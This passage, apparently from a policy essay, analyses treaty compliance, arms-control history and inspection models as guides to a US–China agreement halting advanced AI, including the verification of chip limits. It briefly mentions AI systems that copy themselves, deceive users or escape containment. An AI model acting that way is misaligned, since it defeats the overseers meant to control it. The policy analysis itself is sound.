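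A treaty can get through any of these stages and fail at the next. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but neither has ratified it. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. States can also comply without ratifying. The US Senate never approved SALT II, a 1979 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear missiles and bombers, but both governments said they would respect its limits and largely did so until 1986.

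A treaty can achieve almost nothing even when its members comply almost perfectly. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the international whaling convention, whose members kept to their quotas while whale populations crashed, because the quotas were too high. The quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway, according to *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000). Compliance was also lower than it appeared, because the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures.

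Sometimes a state complies with a treaty by accident. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that Russia's emissions had already fallen far below their 1990 level when it ratified, because the Soviet economy had collapsed.

Meyer is mainly concerned with the opposite case, in which a state breaks a treaty but still behaves better than it would have without one. Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, but a hundredth of the 10²⁷ it would have used without the treaty. Whether the treaty has worked depends on how much compute it takes to build something dangerous, which nobody knows.

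### Why strong terms are harder to sign

In the early 1990s, several scholars were encouraged that states keep most of their treaties with little threat of punishment. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play without mistakes if it chooses easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, so a good compliance record may only mean that they avoided agreements they would have been tempted to break.

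Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. By this measure, the SALT agreements were shallow. The first, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70% by 1985, so it was not hard for either government to respect the treaty, even though the Senate had not approved it.

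An AI agreement could be just as shallow. If the United States and China capped training runs at a level that no company planned to reach for two years, both countries would comply fully during those two years, but the cap would not change any of the models built.

Deeper agreements need stronger threats. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for some number of periods. A threat of two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5%. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so even a threat to punish forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. In an AI agreement, the obvious punishment is to start racing again, which deters a cheater only if it has not already won the race.

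In a 1994 paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett found a similar problem with the number of members. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. In Barrett's model, this means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each of 100 countries can make a cut in pollution that costs it 5 and benefits every country, including itself, by 2. No country would make the cut alone, but three would do so together, because each would get 6 in benefits for a cost of 5. None of the three would leave, since the other two would then stop. But a fourth country would not join, because it gets 6 at no cost by staying out and would get only 8 − 5 = 3 by joining. The treaty therefore has three members, which gain 1 each, although a treaty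 among all 100 would give each country 195.

If each cut benefits every country by only 0.06, it takes 84 members to make the cuts worthwhile. Most of the world therefore joins, but each member gains only 0.04. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members only when full cooperation would be little better than none.

This is less discouraging for AI than for pollution, because two countries do most of the advanced AI development. If one of them left a halt, the other would probably resume development too. A state thinking of leaving would therefore be choosing between the halt and a race, which are worth 3 and 2 to it in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. It would do better to stay, unless it could leave in secret or win before the other caught up.

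A treaty with strict terms can also fail to attract the states whose membership matters most. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. A hundred countries could likewise ban superintelligence without affecting any of the leading AI companies.

### Do treaties change states or attract the willing?

States that sign a treaty may behave better than those that do not for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Researchers have argued about this most carefully over Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which a country can commit itself not to restrict payments to foreigners for imports and other current transactions. In records covering up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, countries that had made this commitment restricted payments in 26% of years, compared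 with 76% for countries that had not. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for observable differences between the countries and estimated that the commitment made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) argued that even this was too high. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed, partly because the IMF encouraged governments to sign once they had already removed their restrictions. She compared the problem to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. Governments that believe in open markets are more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions, but no data set records how strong that belief is. After adjusting for such hidden differences, she concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

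Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, put von Stein's new estimate at 13 points and traced much of the drop to other changes in her statistics. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original one. They also argued that a government may remove its restrictions because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for changes made before signing. And a treaty that attracts willing governments can still hold them to their promises when they are later tempted to break them.

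It would help a halt on AI development if only governments willing to comply signed the treaty. In a trust dilemma, each state needs to know whether the other intends to hold back. A government that planned to cheat would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, so its rival could learn something about its intentions from its willingness to sign a treaty that required inspections. Signing a treaty that imposed no burden would not provide this evidence.

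#### The evidence across many treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, made the broadest attempt to measure what treaties do. They found 224 studies that estimated the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Only about 82 reported enough detail to be combined statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as one of the researchers, Mathieu Poirier, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

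*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. It found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. The treaty with the most harmful results was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

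Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by small groups also seemed to do better than those negotiated by large ones.

There are reasons to doubt that the finding on transparency carries over to AI, though it seems to count against any agreement that relies on inspections alone. In a trust dilemma, each side's behaviour depends on what it knows about the other, whereas a government will not stop torturing prisoners on learning that its neighbour has stopped. The synthesis also left out treaties between only two countries, which include most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Finding no effect is also weak evidence where there are few good studies, a limitation that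 Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge.

The finding on enforcement has more support from individual cases. Downs and colleagues report that from 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were around three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Limits on clusters of AI chips are likewise easier to check than limits on research, because an inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot easily tell what a scientist is working on.

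#### The case for trusting most signatories

Chayes and Chayes think it is reasonable to assume that states tend to comply with treaties, and they disagree with the view that states need to be threatened. They accept that nobody can prove how often states comply. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But officials do not have time to keep reconsidering every treaty, so they follow the established rule, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and may come to see those interests differently during the negotiations.

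On this view, most violations come from unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or changes that a government could not control. Clearer rules, technical help and ways of settling disputes address these problems, while sanctions do not. An AI agreement would certainly run into some of these problems. A company might exceed a limit on training because it counted its calculations differently, or a regulator might have too few engineers to notice.

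McBride and Thierer (2025) take the opposite view in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, claiming that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened. Neither view fits every treaty. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 left some terms unclear, such as what counted as a naval base, but ambiguity does not explain why Japanese and Italian cruisers were 20% heavier than their governments had announced.

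Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, which depends on what the treaty protects. A fishing agreement can still work despite some poaching, but an agreement to halt AI might fail after a single violation if one secret project could produce a superintelligence. Its parties would therefore have good reason to worry about even a small tendency to cheat.

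### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the campaign group PauseAI lists it among successful agreements on dangerous technology and notes that 185 states signed it.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were the depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the governments that keep the treaty and record who has joined. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing. The Soviet leadership signed and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was supposed to develop civilian medicines and vaccines. At its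 height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the plant. The United States could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The outside world learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

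The Soviet leaders had the incentives of a state in a prisoner's dilemma. If the Americans kept their promise, the Soviet Union would be the only superpower with biological weapons, and if the Americans were cheating, it would need its own. Many of the Soviet scientists believed the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had assumed the United States had a secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. Inspections in the 1970s might have removed that excuse, though they would not have removed the temptation to be the only side with the weapons.

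From 1995 to 2001, members tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The convention still has no inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention probably did some good. It gave governments that might have considered biological weapons a reason not to, and those that wanted them had to hide them. But most of the signatories had no programme to give up, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of the convention's effect.

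The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This has helped the ban keep up with technology, because lawyers generally apply such treaties to new techniques that their texts do not mention, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains. But violations are hard to prove, since the same equipment serves both purposes. Inspectors can more easily check the limits on compute in the MIRI draft, but those limits go out of date as algorithms improve. The draft's restrictions on research are more like the convention's ban, and a government could hide forbidden AI research in a university department much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work in a vaccine institute.

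### When do rivals sign arms control agreements?

Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of interstate wars in that time. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that rivals are more likely to sign when domestic upheaval in one country, such as a change of leader or social unrest, makes the other less sure what to expect from it.

This is surprising because uncertainty is usually a reason not to trust a rival, but it can be better than being certain that the rival will cheat. For illustration, a deal might be worth 10 to a state if its rival is sincere and −20 if the rival cheats. Inspections would reduce the loss from cheating to 5, but their expense and the secrets they expose would subtract 2.

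| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −17 | −5.5 |

A state that is almost sure its rival would cheat will not sign an agreement. If political upheaval in the rival state lowers the chance of cheating to 50%, a deal becomes worth having, but only with inspections. Vaynman calls this path "risking". States that already trust each other may not need inspections or even a written agreement. If they become somewhat less sure of each other, they may write their understanding down and add light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. She calls this "hedging".

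Vaynman's opening example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. In September 1987, President Ronald Reagan's advisers argued about how much inspection the treaty needed and whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy. The two leaders signed the treaty that December, with extensive inspections. Vaynman thinks their doubts about each other probably made the treaty possible.

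If she is right, a tight limit makes a treaty harder to sign, but strict inspection can make it easier when rivals distrust each other. The United States and China do, so her account suggests that they would not sign a serious limit on AI without intrusive monitoring. It also suggests that they would be most likely to sign one after a political change in either country, such as when the next American president takes office in January 2029.

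Vaynman explains when states sign arms control agreements but deliberately leaves aside whether those agreements do any good. Political upheaval can make an agreement possible, but it can also bring in a government that abandons it. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### Six possible AI agreements

The table rates six agreements that the United States and China could make. Nobody can measure either quality, so the ratings are rough judgments. The last column assumes that both governments comply.

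| Agreement | Chance that both sign within two years | Reduction in the danger of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in principle | Very small |
| Human control of weapons | High for a declaration, low for a treaty with inspections | Small |
| Shared testing standards | Moderate | Small to moderate |
| Conditional slowdown | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Verified pause | Low | Moderate but temporary |
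| Full halt | Very low | Large while it lasts |

Both governments can benefit from the incident channel they agreed on in September without trusting each other. It could prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, and a warning might help one country contain a system that had escaped in the other. But the channel does not make such an escape less likely.

Trump and Xi already have an oral understanding on human control of weapons. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) argues that a rule requiring a person to authorise lethal force would be self-enforcing, since a military whose weapons escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first. This is convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for air defence or drone swarms, where the side that waits for a person may lose. An inspector also could not easily tell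 whether a drone needs a person's approval, because a software update could change that overnight. China's reluctance is another obstacle. McBride and Thierer note that it declined to sign even a non-binding text on military AI at an international conference. The rule would reduce the harm a faulty military system could do, but it would not cover most work towards superintelligence, which takes place in companies and does not involve weapons.

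Shared testing standards would commit both countries to test advanced models for the same dangers, such as the ability to copy themselves or deceive their users. American officials already want to exchange best practices, and companies in both countries might welcome a single set of tests. The effect would depend mostly on what happened when a model failed. A standard that only required the developer to publish the result would change little, but one that blocked the model's release would start to work like a limit, and governments would bargain much harder over the pass mark. Tests before release also come too late for dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. McBride and Thierer point out that companies have also refused to give government testers early access to their models.

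Under a conditional slowdown, both countries would agree to slow down if AI reached a stated level, such as being able to do most of an AI researcher's work. Such a deal is easier to reach than an immediate pause because a government that thought this level was far off could sign without expecting to slow down soon. Negotiators would also have a reason to set the level too high, as the whaling nations did with their quotas. When a model approached the level, the country in the lead would have the most to lose by admitting it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs considers a conditional slowdown the most thoughtful version of a pause, but expects it to fail because neither side could confirm that the other had slowed down. A slowdown with clear triggers and inspectors already in place could still be quite useful, because it would take effect when the danger was greatest.

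As Fearon's argument implies, a verified pause of, for example, a year would be easier to negotiate than a permanent halt. But the two countries might need most of that year just to set up inspections. A pause would delay dangerous systems for about as long as it lasted, or less if companies kept buying chips during it and trained bigger models afterward. It would reduce the danger for longer only if researchers used the time well or the governments extended it.

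A full halt would reduce the danger most, but it is the agreement Washington and Beijing are least willing to discuss. It would also be the hardest to keep, because the temptation to break it would grow as better algorithms let each side do more with fewer chips. Its rating depends more than any other on the assumption that both sides comply.

### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

The agreements that are easiest to sign would do the least, so their value depends largely on whether they make stronger ones more likely. The Australian Institute of International Affairs expects that they will, because each time both sides keep to a modest rule, they add to a limited record of cooperation that they can build on.

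The studies that Hoffman and colleagues collected found the largest effects around the time a treaty was signed. Hoffman writes that they found much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. He and Poirier infer that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, which is close to what Chayes and Chayes believe. If so, even talks about an incident channel could make officials in both capitals more willing to consider limits. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed when they were already changing their behavior, as von Stein found with the IMF.

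Trade offers the best example of a weak agreement that grew stronger in steps. In 1947 governments began with a loose agreement on tariffs, the GATT, under which a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Over the following decades they agreed on deeper tariff cuts, and in 1995 they created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings took effect unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger enforcement. They think cooperation can begin with undemanding agreements, but doubt that it can go much further unless enforcement grows with it.

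Nuclear testing shows how a small step can replace a larger one. In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from open-air tests alarmed people around the world, and many wanted a ban on all tests. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, partly because they could not agree on inspections for underground explosions. The treaty greatly reduced fallout and with it the public pressure for a complete ban. About two thirds of all American tests took place after 1963. Governments did not adopt a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

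An AI agreement could have a similar result. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and a president could respond with a testing standard that did not slow development. The risk is smaller for an incident channel, which few voters would mistake for a limit on AI.

The case for holding out for a halt instead of taking small steps depends on how those steps would affect the chance of a halt. Suppose a testing standard has a 60% chance of being signed and would cut the danger by 2%, while a halt has a 3% chance and would cut it by half. The expected reductions are 1.2% and 1.5%, which are too close to favor either option when all four numbers are guesses. Pursuing the standard would be well worth it if doing so raised the chance of a halt from 3% to 5%, but would do more harm than good if it lowered that chance to zero.

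The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention also argued over whether to agree on an easier treaty first. In the late 1960s, when governments were discussing a ban on both chemical and biological weapons, Britain proposed starting with biological weapons because a ban on them seemed easier to agree on. Others objected that this would take away the pressure to ban chemical weapons, which armies had actually used on a large scale. The convention included a promise to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and in 1993 governments signed a treaty that bans them and provides for international inspectors. The first treaty therefore did not prevent a stronger one, but the second took another 21 years, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

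The steps most likely to lead to a halt are probably those that set up, even on a small scale, something a halt would need. A testing standard that let each country's engineers watch some of the other's tests would give both sides practice at inspection, which exchanging documents would not. But such a standard would be harder to get signed than a document exchange, and there may not be time for many steps. In the Plan A scenario, if there were no deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

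## Could each side check the other without exposing its own secrets?

Under a halt, the United States and China would each want proof that the other had stopped. But inspectors could also learn things that would help their own government in a conflict, such as where the other side keeps its best chips and how to disable them. A state might refuse inspections for that reason even if it meant to comply.

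### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of the world's output. Rivals could often save money by agreeing to arm less while keeping the same balance of power, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain this, because a state that intends to comply could let its rival inspect.

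In their model, state A worries that state B will arm. A offers B concessions in return for restraint, and B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and A can impose sanctions, attack or build up its own forces. Inspectors make it more likely that A will catch B. They may also recruit spies or find weak points in B's defences, which would help A in a conflict. A deal therefore has to meet two conditions:

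- Transparency: A is likely enough to catch cheating that B prefers to comply.
- Security: A does not learn so much that it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal.

Let *t* be the probability that A catches a secret programme in a given period. The transparency condition sets a lowest acceptable value for *t*, which we can call *L*, and the security condition sets a highest acceptable value, *H*. If spies and satellites alone bring *t* up to *L*, B does not have to admit anyone. Otherwise a deal needs inspections, and it is possible only if

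*L* ≤ *H*.

A simplified example shows how the conditions can clash. Suppose a secret programme has a 20% chance of producing a new weapon in each period, and the weapon would be worth *G* to B. B loses a deal worth 20 if A catches it or if the programme succeeds, because A then sees the weapon. Ignoring the cost of the programme, B complies if

(0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 20 ≥ 0.2 × *G*.

If the weapon is worth 50 to B (*G* = 50), *t* must be at least 37.5%. If it is worth 80, *t* must be at least 75%. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 30 to A, while exploiting what its inspectors have learned is worth 50*t*. A keeps the deal only if *t* is 60% or less. The two states can agree on inspections if the weapon is worth 50 to B, but no level of inspection works if it is worth 80. If A's inspectors learned fewer military secrets, so that exploiting them was worth only 30*t*, a deal would be possible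 in both cases.

In the full model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal to A only whether B is complying, even if B could build a decisive weapon quickly. With good enough inspections, A would see B's weapons programme as it began and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so A would lose nothing by signing. The size of the prize in an AI race therefore does not by itself rule out an agreement.

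The two conditions are hardest to meet when the forbidden activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, or when it happens near other secrets. Inspectors check a ban on making uranium or plutonium for bombs by visiting a few large plants that work slowly, but they would have to search many military bases to check a ban on assembling bombs.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

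After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it still obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections to protect himself, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States could not rely on intelligence without inspectors, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's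 son-in-law defected. No level of inspection would have both satisfied Washington and been safe for Saddam, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report an extra one long before it was ready. Spies could miss smaller violations, such as Japanese and Italian cruisers that exceeded the weight limit, but the British Admiralty thought these mattered little because any large excess would be discovered. The treaties of 1922 and 1930 restrained competition in big warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Japan and Germany ended them.

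The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, as Allied inspectors had in Germany after 1918. But Britain did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. It had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help protect France from German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little it could do to keep that promise. American officials worried that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

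China might object to an inventory of its AI chips for much the same reason Britain objected to inspections. A count lower than Washington expected would encourage American officials who think waiting and tightening export controls will work.

A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them in its own factories. For the 1987 INF Treaty, American negotiators proposed inspecting only one missile production site and devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the site was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments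 thought the inspections were good enough.

The three cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman rely on what officials wrote and said at the time, which is better evidence that the secrets were important than a failed negotiation alone would be. But officials can use secrecy as an excuse. By the late 1980s, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Some of the obstacles to inspecting data centres may also turn out to be excuses.

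### Why AI may be in a "dead zone"

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms to explain why states have managed to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. They found that it mattered how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. It also mattered how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets inspectors might see.

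| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with restricted inspections or none |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no deals |

They call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone". Between 1978 and 1989, for example, the superpowers tried three times to ban weapons that destroy satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Close inspection might have settled such arguments, but by then the armed forces and the economy relied on satellites so widely that the Reagan administration considered exposing their secrets an "unacceptable risk".

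A technology can also become easier to inspect. In 1964, talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos but the space rockets still stood on open pads, and the superpowers agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the fact that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart.

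AI was not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe forecast in their conclusion that it will fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian AI will look alike from outside and both will be in use almost everywhere. They develop the argument in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, where they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors in a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors of its AI models might have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could expose weaknesses throughout its economy and armed forces.

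#### The "AI cartel"

Their alternative is an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware or keep them on separate networks. The cartel would audit its members and supply military AI only to allies that followed the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep their markets. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

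The cartel would not restrict civilian AI development, so it could not serve as a halt. It also rests on the assumption that the first state to reach human-level general AI would not gain an overwhelming advantage. And a state that wanted to hide a weapon could leave off the watermark, in which case inspectors would again have to tell military AI from civilian AI.

Kreps and colleagues also argue that no single power could control AI, because it lacks choke points such as rare materials or specialised factories. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which produced competitive models despite American chip controls. But AI chips do come from very specialised factories, and a state that can get enough chips despite export controls may not be able to hide them from inspectors visiting its data centres.

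### Counting and guarding the chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, argue that this makes it technically feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They deliberately leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles.

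Governments could start an inventory of chips with existing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, estimates that setting up a register of each chip's owner and location would take less than a year. Inspectors would check the register by using the chips' unique identifiers to look for a random sample, which would show whether declared chips had gone missing. A rival would also learn from the register how much computing power a country had and where, which would be useful for planning sabotage.

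Chips could reveal less by reporting only a rough location. Servers around the world would signal each chip and work out its distance from how long the reply took. Scher and Thiergart think this needs two to four years of work, because a state might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

The chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total, as Koopmanschap and Barten report. Governments could learn more than a research group that relies on public sources. But missing even a tiny share of the chips would matter under the MIRI draft, which allows no more than about 16 unmonitored chips in one place. A state that hid 0.1% of the world's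 chips would have about 20,000. If each were as fast as an H100, in about two months they could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the draft permits.

Inspectors could also visit data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), one of several studies to reach this conclusion, rates physical inspection "currently deployable" but notes that visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them. Cameras and guards at the exits could fill the gaps, much as American and Soviet monitors watched the gates of missile factories. Together, inspections, cameras and guards would detect anyone adding, removing or tampering with chips. They would also show a foreign government the building's layout and security, and any other work done there. Companies and armed forces could reduce this exposure by keeping AI chips away from sensitive sites.

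### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show whether someone is using them for forbidden training. This table lists the main ways to find out, with Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how soon each could be ready.

| Method | What it detects or prevents | What it reveals | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | All computing | Almost nothing | Under a year |
| Read the code | Forbidden training | Possibly everything, including the model | No new technology |
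| Limit data flow between small groups of chips | Large runs spread over many groups | Little, and no code | Under a year |
| Compare power use and network traffic with approved work | Unusual activity | Some code, for a short time | Under two years |
| Repeat samples of declared work | False declarations | In principle, only whether the declaration is true | One to five years |
| Put a secure processor beside each chip | Forbidden operations | In principle, only whether the chip obeys the rules | Two to five years |

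The limit on data flow would hinder training large models while still letting a data centre run them. Companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but a much smaller group of chips can answer users' questions. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run text models, though the limit might interfere with images and video.

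A company would keep a full record of its training so that inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trusted. The inspectors would report only whether the results matched. Such a data centre would be hard to build because each government would have to believe that the other could not use it to copy models. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that neutral inspectors can in principle resolve the conflict between transparency and security, but are of little use if one side can infiltrate them, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

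Some recent research aims to reduce this need for trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster, at the data centre's connection to the outside world. Inspectors could use the record as evidence of what the cluster had done, but they would still need other tools to judge whether the work was legal. The method also does not detect undeclared chips.

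#### Can inspectors do this today?

Two of the most detailed studies seem to disagree about how soon states could verify an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

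Harack and colleagues differ from Scher and Thiergart mostly over secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that inspections must protect it. They propose new monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility for confidential checks. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technical tools need years of research, but argue that governments can make up for missing tools by giving inspectors more access. Governments could therefore verify a halt now if they let inspectors read code or switched the chips off. They would have to wait for the missing tools if they wanted to protect their secrets and keep most chips working.

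Even the five-year estimate depends on unfinished research. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposes six overlapping layers of checks and warns that the remaining research problems need significant progress before states can rely on them. These studies are also not fully independent, since Aaron Scher co-wrote the MIRI report and is one of the Oxford study's many authors. Even if work had begun when the Oxford study came out in July 2025, five years would end in 2030, which may be too late on Plan A's timeline.

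### Finding chips that a state has hidden

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without the other government's permission. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but may miss smaller ones. The main clue is cooling equipment, which other data centres and some factories also have. Agencies can also use power records, intercepted messages and human sources.

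These methods work today and do not require the inspected state to reveal anything. But if the spying government publishes its evidence of cheating, it may show the other side how it got the evidence and lose the source.

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal a project's purpose, which satellites cannot. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective and think inspectors could start tracking key experts within a year. Few people have the necessary skills, so it would be noticeable if several suddenly disappeared from public work. Interviews could expose trade secrets, though negotiators could limit the questions.

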